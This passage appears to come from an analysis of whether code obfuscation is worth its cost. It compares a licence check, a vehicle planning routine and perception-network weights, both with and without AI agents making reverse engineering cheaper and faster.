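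Without obfuscation, the rival's engineers need five months. The rival spends $350,000, has the method for 19 months and gains $1.9 million. With obfuscation, the engineers need 15 months, and the rival would spend $950,000 to gain $900,000, so the project would lose money. If the rival goes ahead anyway, the ten-month delay still saves the maker $1 million. Obfuscation costs the maker $400,000, mostly for testing and debugging, so it is worth the money whether or not the rival goes ahead.

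If AI agents cut the rival's labour cost to a tenth, breaking the obfuscated planner costs $140,000, including equipment, and is very profitable again. Whether obfuscation is still worth buying for the maker depends on how long the work takes. If it still takes 15 months, perhaps because the rival has to test every finding on a car, obfuscation delays the rival by ten months and is worth buying. If the engineers also finish ten times faster, the delay shrinks to one month, and the maker spends $400,000 to save $100,000.

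The table compares this planner with a check that unlocks a paid feature and with the weights of a perception network. The assumptions are that agents make the work ten times cheaper and ten times faster, and that the analyst attempts it in every case.

| | Licence check | Planning routine | Perception network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's loss per month after a break | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
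| Analyst's time, without and with obfuscation | 0.5 and 3 months | 5 and 15 months | 3 and 4 months |
| Analyst's cost, without and with obfuscation | $15,000 and $65,000 | $350,000 and $950,000 | $230,000 and $290,000 |
| Delay gained | 2.5 months | 10 months | 1 month |
| Cost of obfuscation to the maker | $50,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| Maker's net gain | $450,000 | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| Analyst's cost with agents, without and with obfuscation | $6,000 and $11,000 | $80,000 and $140,000 | $68,000 and $74,000 |
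| Delay gained against agents | About a week | 1 month | About 3 days |
| Maker's net gain against agents | $0 | −$300,000 | −$120,000 |

Obfuscating the licence check barely slows the software, because the check seldom runs. The table covers only the case where the analyst has to read the check's code. If an attacker uses a device that sends the check false messages instead, obfuscation does not delay the attack.

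Obfuscation covers the code that loads the network's weights, but not the weights themselves. The maker would probably do better to spend the $150,000 on keeping the decryption key inside the hardware.

The planner's result depends heavily on the cost of obfuscation. At a loss of $100,000 a month, a $400,000 protection must delay reverse engineering by at least four months to pay for itself. Lighter obfuscation that costs $50,000 and gains one month would be worth buying even against agents. The result also depends on how likely anyone is to try. If the chance is one in four, the expected saving from a ten-month delay falls to $250,000, so the $400,000 protection would not be worth buying even without agents.

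Nobody has measured how much agents reduce the cost of reverse engineering a real planner, so a tenfold cut is an assumption. A maker could estimate the reduction by paying a team to attack its own software with the latest agents, and repeating the test when better agents come out.
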